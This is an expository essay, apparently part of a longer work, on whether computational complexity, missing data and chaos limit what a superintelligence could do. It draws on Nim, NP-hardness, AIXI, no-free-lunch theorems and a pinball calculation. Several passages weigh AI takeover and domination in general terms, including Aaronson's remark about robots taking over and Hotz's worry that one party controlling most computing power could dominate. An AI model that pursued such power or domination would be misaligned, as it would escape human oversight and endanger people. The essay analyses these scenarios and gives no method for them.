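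To solve a game in practice, a computer has to examine enough of its positions. Schaeffer's team examined only some of the $10^{20}$ positions in checkers. They worked backward to build a table of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and forward from the opening until the lines of play reached the table, skipping moves that could not change the result. The project took 18 years, and the final proof needed about $10^{14}$ calculations. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives checkers as an example of a problem that allows no further improvement once it is solved. Othello has about $10^{28}$ positions, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that it, like checkers, is a draw.

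Chess is much larger than checkers, with about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, and its complete endgame tables cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces. Checkers has on the order of $10^{20}$ positions, and the proof that solved it took about $10^{14}$ calculations, which cut the exponent by roughly a third. If a similar saving were possible in chess, a proof would need about $10^{30}$ calculations. A million computers, each doing a billion calculations a second, would take more than 30 million years to finish it.

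### A large game with a simple rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, there are 431,128 ways to play the game from start to finish, too many for a person to work through when choosing a first move.

In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule that makes the search unnecessary. Write each heap in binary, as a sum of 4s, 2s and 1s, and count the 1s in each column:

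| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A winning move makes every count even. Only the 2s column has an odd count, so the player has to change one heap's digit in that column. That would turn the heap of 4 into 6 or the heap of 5 into 7, but players can't add objects, so the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

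The rule works because a player who faces all even counts has to make at least one of them odd, since her move changes the digits of just one heap. Her opponent can then always make the counts even again. He finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips that heap's digit in every odd column. The heap gets smaller because its leftmost change is from 1 to 0. The empty table also has all even counts, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last object.

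With three heaps of a billion objects each, Nim has about $10^{27}$ positions, more than checkers, but the rule for perfect play requires counting only 30 columns of binary digits. The game is hard only for players who don't know the rule. Someone who had only tried searching through the moves could easily have believed that nobody would ever play it perfectly.

### Games that stay hard for every player

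Nobody has found a rule like Bouton's for chess, and for larger boards there can't be one. Complexity theorists study chess on a board of $n$ by $n$ squares, with more pieces to match and no limit on the number of moves. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time required to work out who wins from an arbitrary position grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983.

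Both proofs show how to set up a position in which the players' moves imitate any calculation that runs for an exponentially long time, and the answer determines who wins. A quick method for judging every position would therefore also do all these calculations quickly. But mathematicians had already proved in the 1960s that some of them have no quick method.

Missing information can make planning harder to compute as well as riskier. Suppose a doctor chooses among tests and treatments without seeing the disease directly. Her best next step may depend on every result so far. After 10 tests with two possible results each, there are 1,024 possible histories, and after 50 there are more than $10^{15}$. If she could see the state of the disease, she could ignore the histories, and the time needed to plan would grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.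 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden states over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, given unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that these problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The same uncertainty surrounds a larger and more familiar family of problems called NP, whose answers are quick to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But the number of possible groups of 300 among three billion users has more than 2,200 digits,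 and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

### What the theorems leave out

We can't infer how hard a game is at a fixed size from theorems about how its difficulty grows with board size. In complexity theory, chess on the ordinary board is trivial, because a finite table could list the best move in every position. No one could build that table, but this doesn't follow from the theorem about $n$ by $n$ chess. The theorem would still be true if a laptop could solve chess on an 8 by 8 board in a second and only became too slow at 80 by 80.

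The theorems also concern exact answers in every case, including positions that were contrived for the proof and look nothing like those in real games. Typical cases can be far easier. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the classic NP-hard problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a 2012 study by Jussi Rintanen, whose program turned a satellite-planning problem into a SAT problem with 19.89 million choices and about 70 million conditions. The number of possible combinations has almost six million digits. After translating the problem, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds.

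Finally, the theorems are about perfect play, and chess programs beat us without it. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about robots taking over the world. They wouldn't need a fast method for every NP problem. They would need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. (A heuristic is a rough method that usually works.)

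### The argument that complexity limits AI

Several critics have cited computational complexity as a limit on AI. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a narrower claim in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would then improve itself at a runaway pace, partly because even exponentially growing computing power is "no match for computational complexity."

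Gwern fills in the gaps in the argument and sets it out in eight steps, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when it is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
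5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, so will all AIs together.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every one of the first five questionable or false.

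The travelling-salesman problem is a good test of the first two. A salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. The problem is NP-hard, and with 85,900 cities the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with that many cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They could establish this without finding the shortest route because they had calculated a length that no route can beat.

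Although the problem is NP-hard, people using computers have come very close to a perfect answer. Its hardness also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would do much better than we do. If a company spent $100 million driving the world tour, even a perfect planner could save it less than $50,000.

An agent can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. Gwern mentions warehouse robots that can't find their way around as well as a person. Their owners put barcodes on the floor so the robots can always locate themselves. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that "outside of breaking codes" he can't easily think of a practical problem that still needs a fast method for everything in NP.

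Walsh anticipates part of this reply. He grants that AI often uses heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but says there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics." A result from October 2026 supports him. Suppose you want to divide the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Later researchers showed that doing better in every case is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. OpenAI has now proved the conjecture, as Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More*. If P and NP differ, then, no quick method can guarantee more than 87.8% for every network, though a method can do much better on real ones.

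The third premise contains the best part of the argument. Compare two players who use the same method, one of whom can carry out a million steps and the other a trillion:

| Steps needed for size $n$ | Largest size in a million steps | Largest size in a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $2^n$ | 19 | 39 |

When the work doubles with every unit of size, a millionfold increase in speed raises the size of problem that can be solved in the same time by only about 20 units. A superintelligence that was only a faster version of us would therefore gain very little on such a problem. But a better method can move a problem to a different row of the table, as Bouton's rule does for Nim. Yampolskiy overlooks this when he quotes his earlier conclusion that better approximate answers to hard problems will come from more hardware, not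 higher intelligence. The near-perfect tour of the world required clever algorithms as well as fast computers.

Naam's own calculation has a similar weakness. He argues that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of the AI's own intelligence. But as Gwern points out, the AI could make a successor as intelligent as itself by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, while an AI might acquire more.

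If returns do diminish, the total improvement may or may not have a ceiling. Walsh gives the example of an AI that improves by half as much in each generation as in the one before, which would never get beyond doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replies with the series $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy has evidence about which series AI resembles.

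Gwern disputes the fourth premise by pointing to competitions in which a small advantage brings a large reward. If a shipping company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million uses better planning to cut its costs by 1%, its profit rises by almost a third. He also notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at anything, and that a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably brought less than the one before, but humans still took over the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have three times as many as we do and didn't take over the planet.

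The fifth premise doesn't account for repetition. Gwern uses Elo ratings to give the chess program Komodo an expected score of 94% per game against Carlsen at his peak. If that were its probability of winning each game, it would have about a 99.8% chance of winning the majority of a five-game match, though draws are common at that level. The seventh step fails for a related reason, because many AIs can do what one can't. A country finds a world champion at Go by testing millions of children and training the best for 15 years or more, whereas anyone with the files can copy AlphaZero onto another computer.

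Gwern's replies refute the argument that complexity makes AI weak, but they don't show that AI will be strong. Gwern concludes that we can infer little from complexity classes either way, except that neither people nor machines are omnipotent.

### Rivals with computers of their own

Complexity theory gives more support to Hotz's point that the world contains rival computers, while a Go board doesn't. In general, no method of predicting what a computer program will do is much faster than running it. A rival with enough computing power can also calculate your prediction and do the opposite. Two programs playing rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other correctly, because each would then choose the move that beats the other's.

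A chess program searches for a move that is good against every reply, so it can largely ignore how its opponent thinks. A trader can't, because whether a share is worth buying today depends on what other traders and their computers will pay for it tomorrow.

Hotz infers that a system can't become superhuman at the whole world by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at chess, unless it has enormously more computing power than everybody else. He expects computing power to remain spread among many owners. He thinks the danger would be something like a "51% attack", in which somebody who controls most of the computing power behind a digital currency can rewrite its records. He therefore opposes legal caps on computing power for AI, since a single person who broke the cap could come to dominate.

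He allows for one exception, a trick that makes one group's AI $10^{20}$ times as efficient, but he says this never happens, just as nobody has a steam engine $10^{20}$ times as efficient as everyone else's. But steam engines have a physical limit that methods of calculation don't. An engine that turns 1% of its heat into work can't improve more than a hundredfold. For three heaps of a billion objects, Bouton's rule replaces a table of $10^{27}$ positions with a count of 30 columns, a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. Nobody has found anything comparable for thinking in general, and rivals might soon copy it if somebody did. Still, a player's share of the world's computers is a poor measure of its strength if its methods are much better than its rivals'.

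### Hard problems that AI settled in 2026

In 2026 AI settled several famous problems, some of which had been hard only for people. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20 Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had produced with Anthropic's models. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody asked him at dinner the night before the release whether an AI would still need several more years to prove it.

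The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independently written programs had checked it. As with the 300 friends on Facebook, checking the answer was far easier than finding it. Searching for a proof of a given length is an NP problem, and if P and NP differ, no quick method will find every proof that exists. Myhrvold thought this kind of difficulty would protect mathematicians' jobs. But Alpöge needed to prove only one statement, so the difficulty of the worst case didn't matter.

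A problem about networks shows limited search even more clearly. The task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible road between them. A method is linear if its work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had long had a linear method that used random choices and an almost linear one that didn't. They spent decades looking for a linear method without randomness, and Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, worked on it for about two years. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one, and they wrote that an OpenAI model had generated all the main ideas, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Nobody will improve on it by more than a constant factor, since any method has to read the list of roads.

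AI found both a better method for multiplying matrices and a proof that no better one exists. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices, here square tables of numbers with $n$ rows, takes about $n^3$ steps. By August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, $n^{2.25}$ is a thousand times smaller than $n^3$, though this ignores constant factors, which are often enormous for such methods. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch writes that he thought 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it never occurred to him that anybody would prove it. OpenAI proved it in November. The exponent had stayed near 2.37 because people hadn't found a better method, but no method can lower it below 2.25.

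The most celebrated new lower bound concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, the permanent takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the chosen numbers, and adds up the products. The determinant does the same but subtracts half of the products. If the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways of giving every worker a different job. The determinant has a shortcut because the minus signs let most of the work cancel out. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut, which theorists write as VP ≠ VNP.

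Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on November 23. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications requires at least

$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

steps for a table with $n$ rows, where $c$ is some positive constant. The exponent of $n$ keeps growing, so no polynomial method exists, and no superintelligence will find one.

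But the exponent grows very slowly. If $c$ were 1, the minimum would reach only $n^3$ for a table with 134 million rows. The best known exact method takes about $2^n$ steps, which is already hopeless for a few hundred rows. Most of the practical difficulty of the permanent is therefore still unproven, and a much better method might exist. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast approximation. When no number in the table is negative, a randomized method published by Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda in the early 2000s can estimate the permanent as closely as you like in polynomial time.

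AI has also shown that one problem takes fewer steps to solve than experts widely assumed it must. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that when each condition in SAT mentions three choices, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of choices and $c$ is some positive constant. Researchers had used it to derive minimum running times for many other problems. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. An Anthropic model had independently found such a method on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

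The discovery will not help anyone solve a real SAT problem. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ choices and conditions, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. A theorem about how running time grows can thus be just as misleading when it shows that a faster method exists as when it rules one out.

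OpenAI's October 6 release contained solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow notes that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. We can't tell from the failures whether the unsolved problems are inherently hard or whether the AI, like the people before it, has yet to find the right approach. Experts disagree about this even for P versus NP. Fortnow believes that it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far."

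## What reasoning can and cannot find out about hidden rules

Players in complexity theory know the rules of their game and only have to work out the consequences. In most real situations, a player also has to find out the rules, partly by thinking and partly by trying things. A superintelligence would presumably be better than us at both, but how much better depends on what its observations contain.

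### A score for playing unknown games

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes "an arbitrary game with unknown rules" mathematically. Each turn, an agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. Nobody tells the agent how the environment works or what earns a reward.

In one example, a player wins a dollar for each correct guess of how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, both land heads in 64% of rounds, so the best guess is two. An attentive player can discover this hidden rule and switch to guessing two.

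Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. Environments may involve chance.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
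- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly don't.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have worked and repeats them scores higher.

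The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It begins by treating each environment's weight as its probability, revises the probabilities after every observation, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, however fast. To find the shortest program that produces something, you have to know what all the shorter programs produce. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which.

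Any agent that a computer can run will also miss some patterns. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that for every program that predicts a sequence of bits, there is another, about as fast, that confidently predicts the opposite. On some sequences, the second program is right every time. A superintelligence running on a computer would therefore fall short of AIXI, though this leaves open how far it would surpass us.

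### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ gives the same first four terms and then 58. The observations cannot rule out 58, so anyone who answers 10 is assuming something about which rules are likely.

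The economists Dominitz and Manski write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that they know of no serious foundation for the assumption that simpler environments are more likely to be real. An environment's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of its description, but Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

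Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a perverse choice of language can matter enormously. They constructed one that makes AIXI almost certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed routine. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as the rewards are tolerable. Even with unlimited computing power, it never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because it would have to depart from the routine to find out.

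A player can also follow Occam's razor correctly and lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the 13th note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. A superintelligence that had seen only the first twelve rounds would have no reason to expect the shot.

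### A version restricted to games

Universal intelligence is impossible to compute exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical approximation. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed restricting the environments to games. They write each game in a special description language and replace Kolmogorov complexity with

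$$K(\mu)=l(\mu)+\log\tau(\mu),$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of the game's description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the time a computer needs to run it. A tester draws games at random, with simpler games more likely, and averages the agent's results. The agent has a limited amount of time for each game and can spend some of it practising before its score starts to count.

The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in the language of Stanford's general game-playing competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. If a tester gives more weight to games with shorter rules, using Ludi would therefore give much more weight to games like tic-tac-toe. Researchers have since tested AI systems on games without instructions. But a good score on such a test is evidence about the real world only if the world resembles the games in the sample.

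### The combination lock

Suppose that a lock has a six-digit code, which its owner chose at random, and that a wrong code simply leaves it shut. There are a million codes. In whatever order a player tries them, the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the average number of tries is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=500{,}000.5.$$

A superintelligence guessing a random six-digit lock code can do no better than a child who counts up from 000000, because the only way to improve on random guessing is to avoid repeating a code. Someone who forgot every failed try and kept guessing at random would need a million tries on average. If the lock jams permanently after ten wrong codes, every player who avoids repeats has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

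This environment is also very simple in Legg and Hutter's sense, because a program for the lock needs only a few rules and about 20 bits to store the code. A rule with a short description can therefore still be hard to discover.

Now suppose the lock has a light above each digit that comes on when the digit is right. The player tries 000000. Even if no light comes on, the try rules out every code containing a zero, 468,559 in all, whereas a failed try on the plain lock rules out one. The player then tries 111111, 222222 and so on up to 888888. Any digit still unknown must be a 9, so the tenth try opens the lock.

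| What a wrong try reveals | Fewest tries that are sure to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Only that the code is wrong | 1,000,000 |
| Whether the right code is a higher or lower number | 20 |
| How many digits are right | Between 9 and 50 |
| Which digits are right | 10 |

With higher-or-lower feedback, the player can halve the remaining range with each try. If the lock shows only how many digits are right, the player can find the code within 50 tries by changing one digit at a time. No method can guarantee success in fewer than nine tries. Each wrong try has only six possible results, from zero to five digits right, so eight tries can distinguish at most 335,923 codes.

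How much intelligence helps depends on the feedback. On the lock with lights, a player who ignores them still needs about 500,000 tries on average, while one who understands them needs at most ten. On the plain lock, both players do equally badly. But once somebody has thought of the ten-try method, even a superintelligence can't guarantee opening the lock with lights in fewer tries.

A burglar may also be able to listen for clicks, look for worn buttons or drill through the door. If she learns that the owner used a date from the last hundred years, written as six digits, only about 36,500 codes remain and she needs about 18,000 tries on average. The average of 500,000 applies only if the code is random and she can do nothing except enter codes.

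### No free lunch

On the plain lock, you learn nothing from a failed try about which of the remaining codes is right. The "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, apply the same idea to learning in general. Suppose a panel has ten buttons, each of which turns on either a green or a red lamp. You press nine and get green every time. Of the 1,024 possible panels, two fit what you have seen, and they differ only in the color of the tenth lamp. If all panels are equally likely, the tenth lamp is as likely to be red as green.

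Averaged over every possible panel, then, all methods of prediction, even perverse ones, are right half the time on buttons that nobody has pressed. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who chooses whichever learning method has done best in tests does no better than one who chooses whichever has done worst.

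*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats this as a limit on general AI, and correctly argues that no learner can be general without assuming something about which tasks it will face. The same is true of people. If the theorems showed that a superintelligence couldn't learn faster than we do, they would also show that we couldn't learn faster than someone who guesses at random. We evidently do learn faster than that, so the world must differ from an average over all possible worlds.

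Almost all the possibilities in that average have no pattern. Of all strings of bits of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. By contrast, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) greatly compressed a wide range of real datasets in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images. Neural networks designed to recognize pictures learned to make predictions from these images, although the tables looked nothing like photographs, which suggests that quite different problems share some structure.

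Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes when all search methods do equally well on average. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, this happens only if shuffling the values in any problem gives another problem in the set. Searching for the highest point in a mountain range does not meet this condition, because real mountains have slopes that a climber can follow, and shuffling the heights would put summits next to valley floors at random.

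Wolpert, who never claimed that all problems are equally likely, warns that showing they aren't doesn't tell us which learning method to use. Past success can't tell us either without a further assumption, because predicting which method will work next is another learning problem. The justification for learning has this gap whether the learner is a person or a machine.

### Small worlds and the ludic fallacy

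The lock and the panel are small worlds in Savage's sense, because a player can list everything that might happen. In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the name "ludic fallacy" to treating life as a game with known odds. His best example is a casino, where the odds are known. The casino had spent heavily on managing gambling risks and catching cheats, but its largest losses had other causes. A tiger mauled a star performer, which cost about $100 million. An employee who was supposed to send forms to the tax authorities hid them under his desk for years.

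Taleb also imagines asking two men about a supposedly fair coin that has landed heads 99 times in a row. Dr. John, an engineer, says the chance of tails on the next toss is still one half. Fat Tony, a street-smart trader, puts it at no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded. Fat Tony is right, since a fair coin would do this only about once in $6\times10^{29}$ attempts. Even someone who initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the coin had two heads should now be almost sure that it does.

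The ludic fallacy is a good reason not to infer from chess that a superintelligence would control events in the world. But Fat Tony also shows that some players are better than others at noticing when the game they are in differs from the one described to them. The casino failed to find the tax forms because it didn't search enough, since anyone who looked under the desk could have found them. More thought might not have revealed what the tiger would do.

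No checklist can guarantee that a player has considered everything. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that a procedure for testing whether a model of the situation is adequate needs its own list of what to check, and the list may leave something out. A superintelligence's list could be far longer than ours and still be incomplete.

### Data that nobody has

Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will do better than people when data are missing. They discuss an election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people in the sample responded. Let $r$ be the share who responded, $s$ the support among them, and $u$ the support among everyone else. Total support is then

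$$rs+(1-r)u.$$

The poll contains no information about $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so without further assumptions, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll a thousand times as large with the same response rate would measure $s$ more precisely, but neither it nor a faster computer would provide any information about $u$.

Medicine has a deeper version of the problem. If a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what would have happened had she taken drug B. In a trial that assigns drugs at random, doctors can compare average outcomes in two similar groups, but some patients drop out or don't take their pills, so data are missing again.

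Researchers need either a different kind of data or an assumption to narrow the range. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. A weaker assumption, that the two groups' support differs by at most five percentage points, would put Trump's support between about 49% and 59%. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable.

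So greater computing power does not supply missing data. Dominitz and Manski also conclude that AI on its present path will not beat people at choosing credible assumptions, because published machine-learning methods mostly rely on the same doubtful assumptions that statisticians make. That is a fair criticism of the methods, but it doesn't show that people are close to the limit. Dominitz and Manski suggest combining election results with follow-up studies of people who didn't respond. A cleverer researcher might design better studies or notice relevant records that others had overlooked. They also allow that a new kind of AI might someday find an approach that no human can now imagine.

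### How much a clever observer can extract

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, makes the best case that we waste the data we have. People on an Earth full of geniuses receive a message from the stars at one bit per second. After about four and a half hours, it seems to start repeating. When they divide it into groups of 32 bits, the first group differs from the second in only 7 bits and from the 513th in only 6, whereas unrelated groups would differ in about 16. They infer that the message is some kind of picture, with rows 512 groups long. From a few such pictures, they work out basic laws of the aliens' physics.

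The story is fiction, but people really have been slow to learn from what they see. They watched things fall for thousands of years before Galileo worked out that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. The observations needed to suggest the rule had always been available, but people lacked the idea and careful ways of measuring.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* quotes another of Yudkowsky's claims, that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are enough to estimate the apple's acceleration. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. But checking that the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame, and no webcam could detect the difference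 between Einstein's and Newton's predictions, which is much smaller than an atom.

An observer can think of a theory without having evidence that favours it over its rivals. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he says relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. In a discussion of *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, somebody cited a computer program as support for Yudkowsky's claim, and he agreed with a critic that it didn't support it. The program's makers had programmed it to look for conservation laws, which was most of the task.

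His argument works where the data contain a pattern that people have missed, but the plain lock has no pattern. After 1,000 failed tries, the remaining 999,000 codes fit the observations equally well, and the child with a list has learned as much as AIXI could. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Roughly, a program can predict data better than an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power only if the program already contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks, and no program can create such information from nothing.

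The owner of the software firm could find the clause in her lease by reading more carefully, but the buyer's limit of 11 million dollars is not in anything she can read. If the buyer said honestly whether it would accept each price, she could find the limit among 1,000 possible prices with ten questions, halving the range each time. But the buyer has good reason to refuse prices it would be willing to pay, so she learns much less from a refusal than she would from the higher-or-lower lock.

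## How far chaotic systems can be predicted or steered

A player can know every rule of a system, measure its state very precisely, and still be unable to predict it for long. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole part whenever the result is 1 or more. The rule is fully known and has no randomness. But if you know the starting number only to six decimal places, you know almost nothing about its value after 20 steps, because an error of one millionth doubles 20 times and grows to about one.

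Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. They have sensitive dependence on starting conditions, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. Suppose that an error grows by a factor of $g$ at every step, so that a starting error of $\delta_0$ becomes $\delta_0 g^n$ after $n$ steps. If a prediction is useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, the prediction horizon is

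$$n=\frac{\log(\Delta/\delta_0)}{\log g}.$$

A measurement $k$ times as precise adds $\log k/\log g$ steps to the horizon, whatever the original precision. With the doubling rule, a thousandfold improvement adds about 10 steps and a millionfold one about 20. Heninger and Johnson therefore say that reducing the starting uncertainty to see further ahead brings only "logarithmic returns".

### The pinball calculation

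AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks at the corners of a triangle, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. Each disk has a radius of $R=2$ centimetres, and the gaps between disks are $L=5$ centimetres wide.

Let $b$ be the distance by which the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk if the ball could pass through it. The ball then hits the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b=R\sin\theta$. A second ball on a parallel path a tiny distance $db$ away hits at an angle that differs by $d\theta=db/(R\cos\theta)$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the two balls leave at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

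$$2L\,d\theta=\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db\;\ge\;\frac{2L}{R}\,db=5\,db.$$

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the diameter of an atom, it reaches at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Uncertainty in the starting position | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
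|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| The diameter of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of the diameter of an atom | 16.2 |

A thousandfold better measurement buys only $\log 1000/\log 5\approx4.3$ more bounces.

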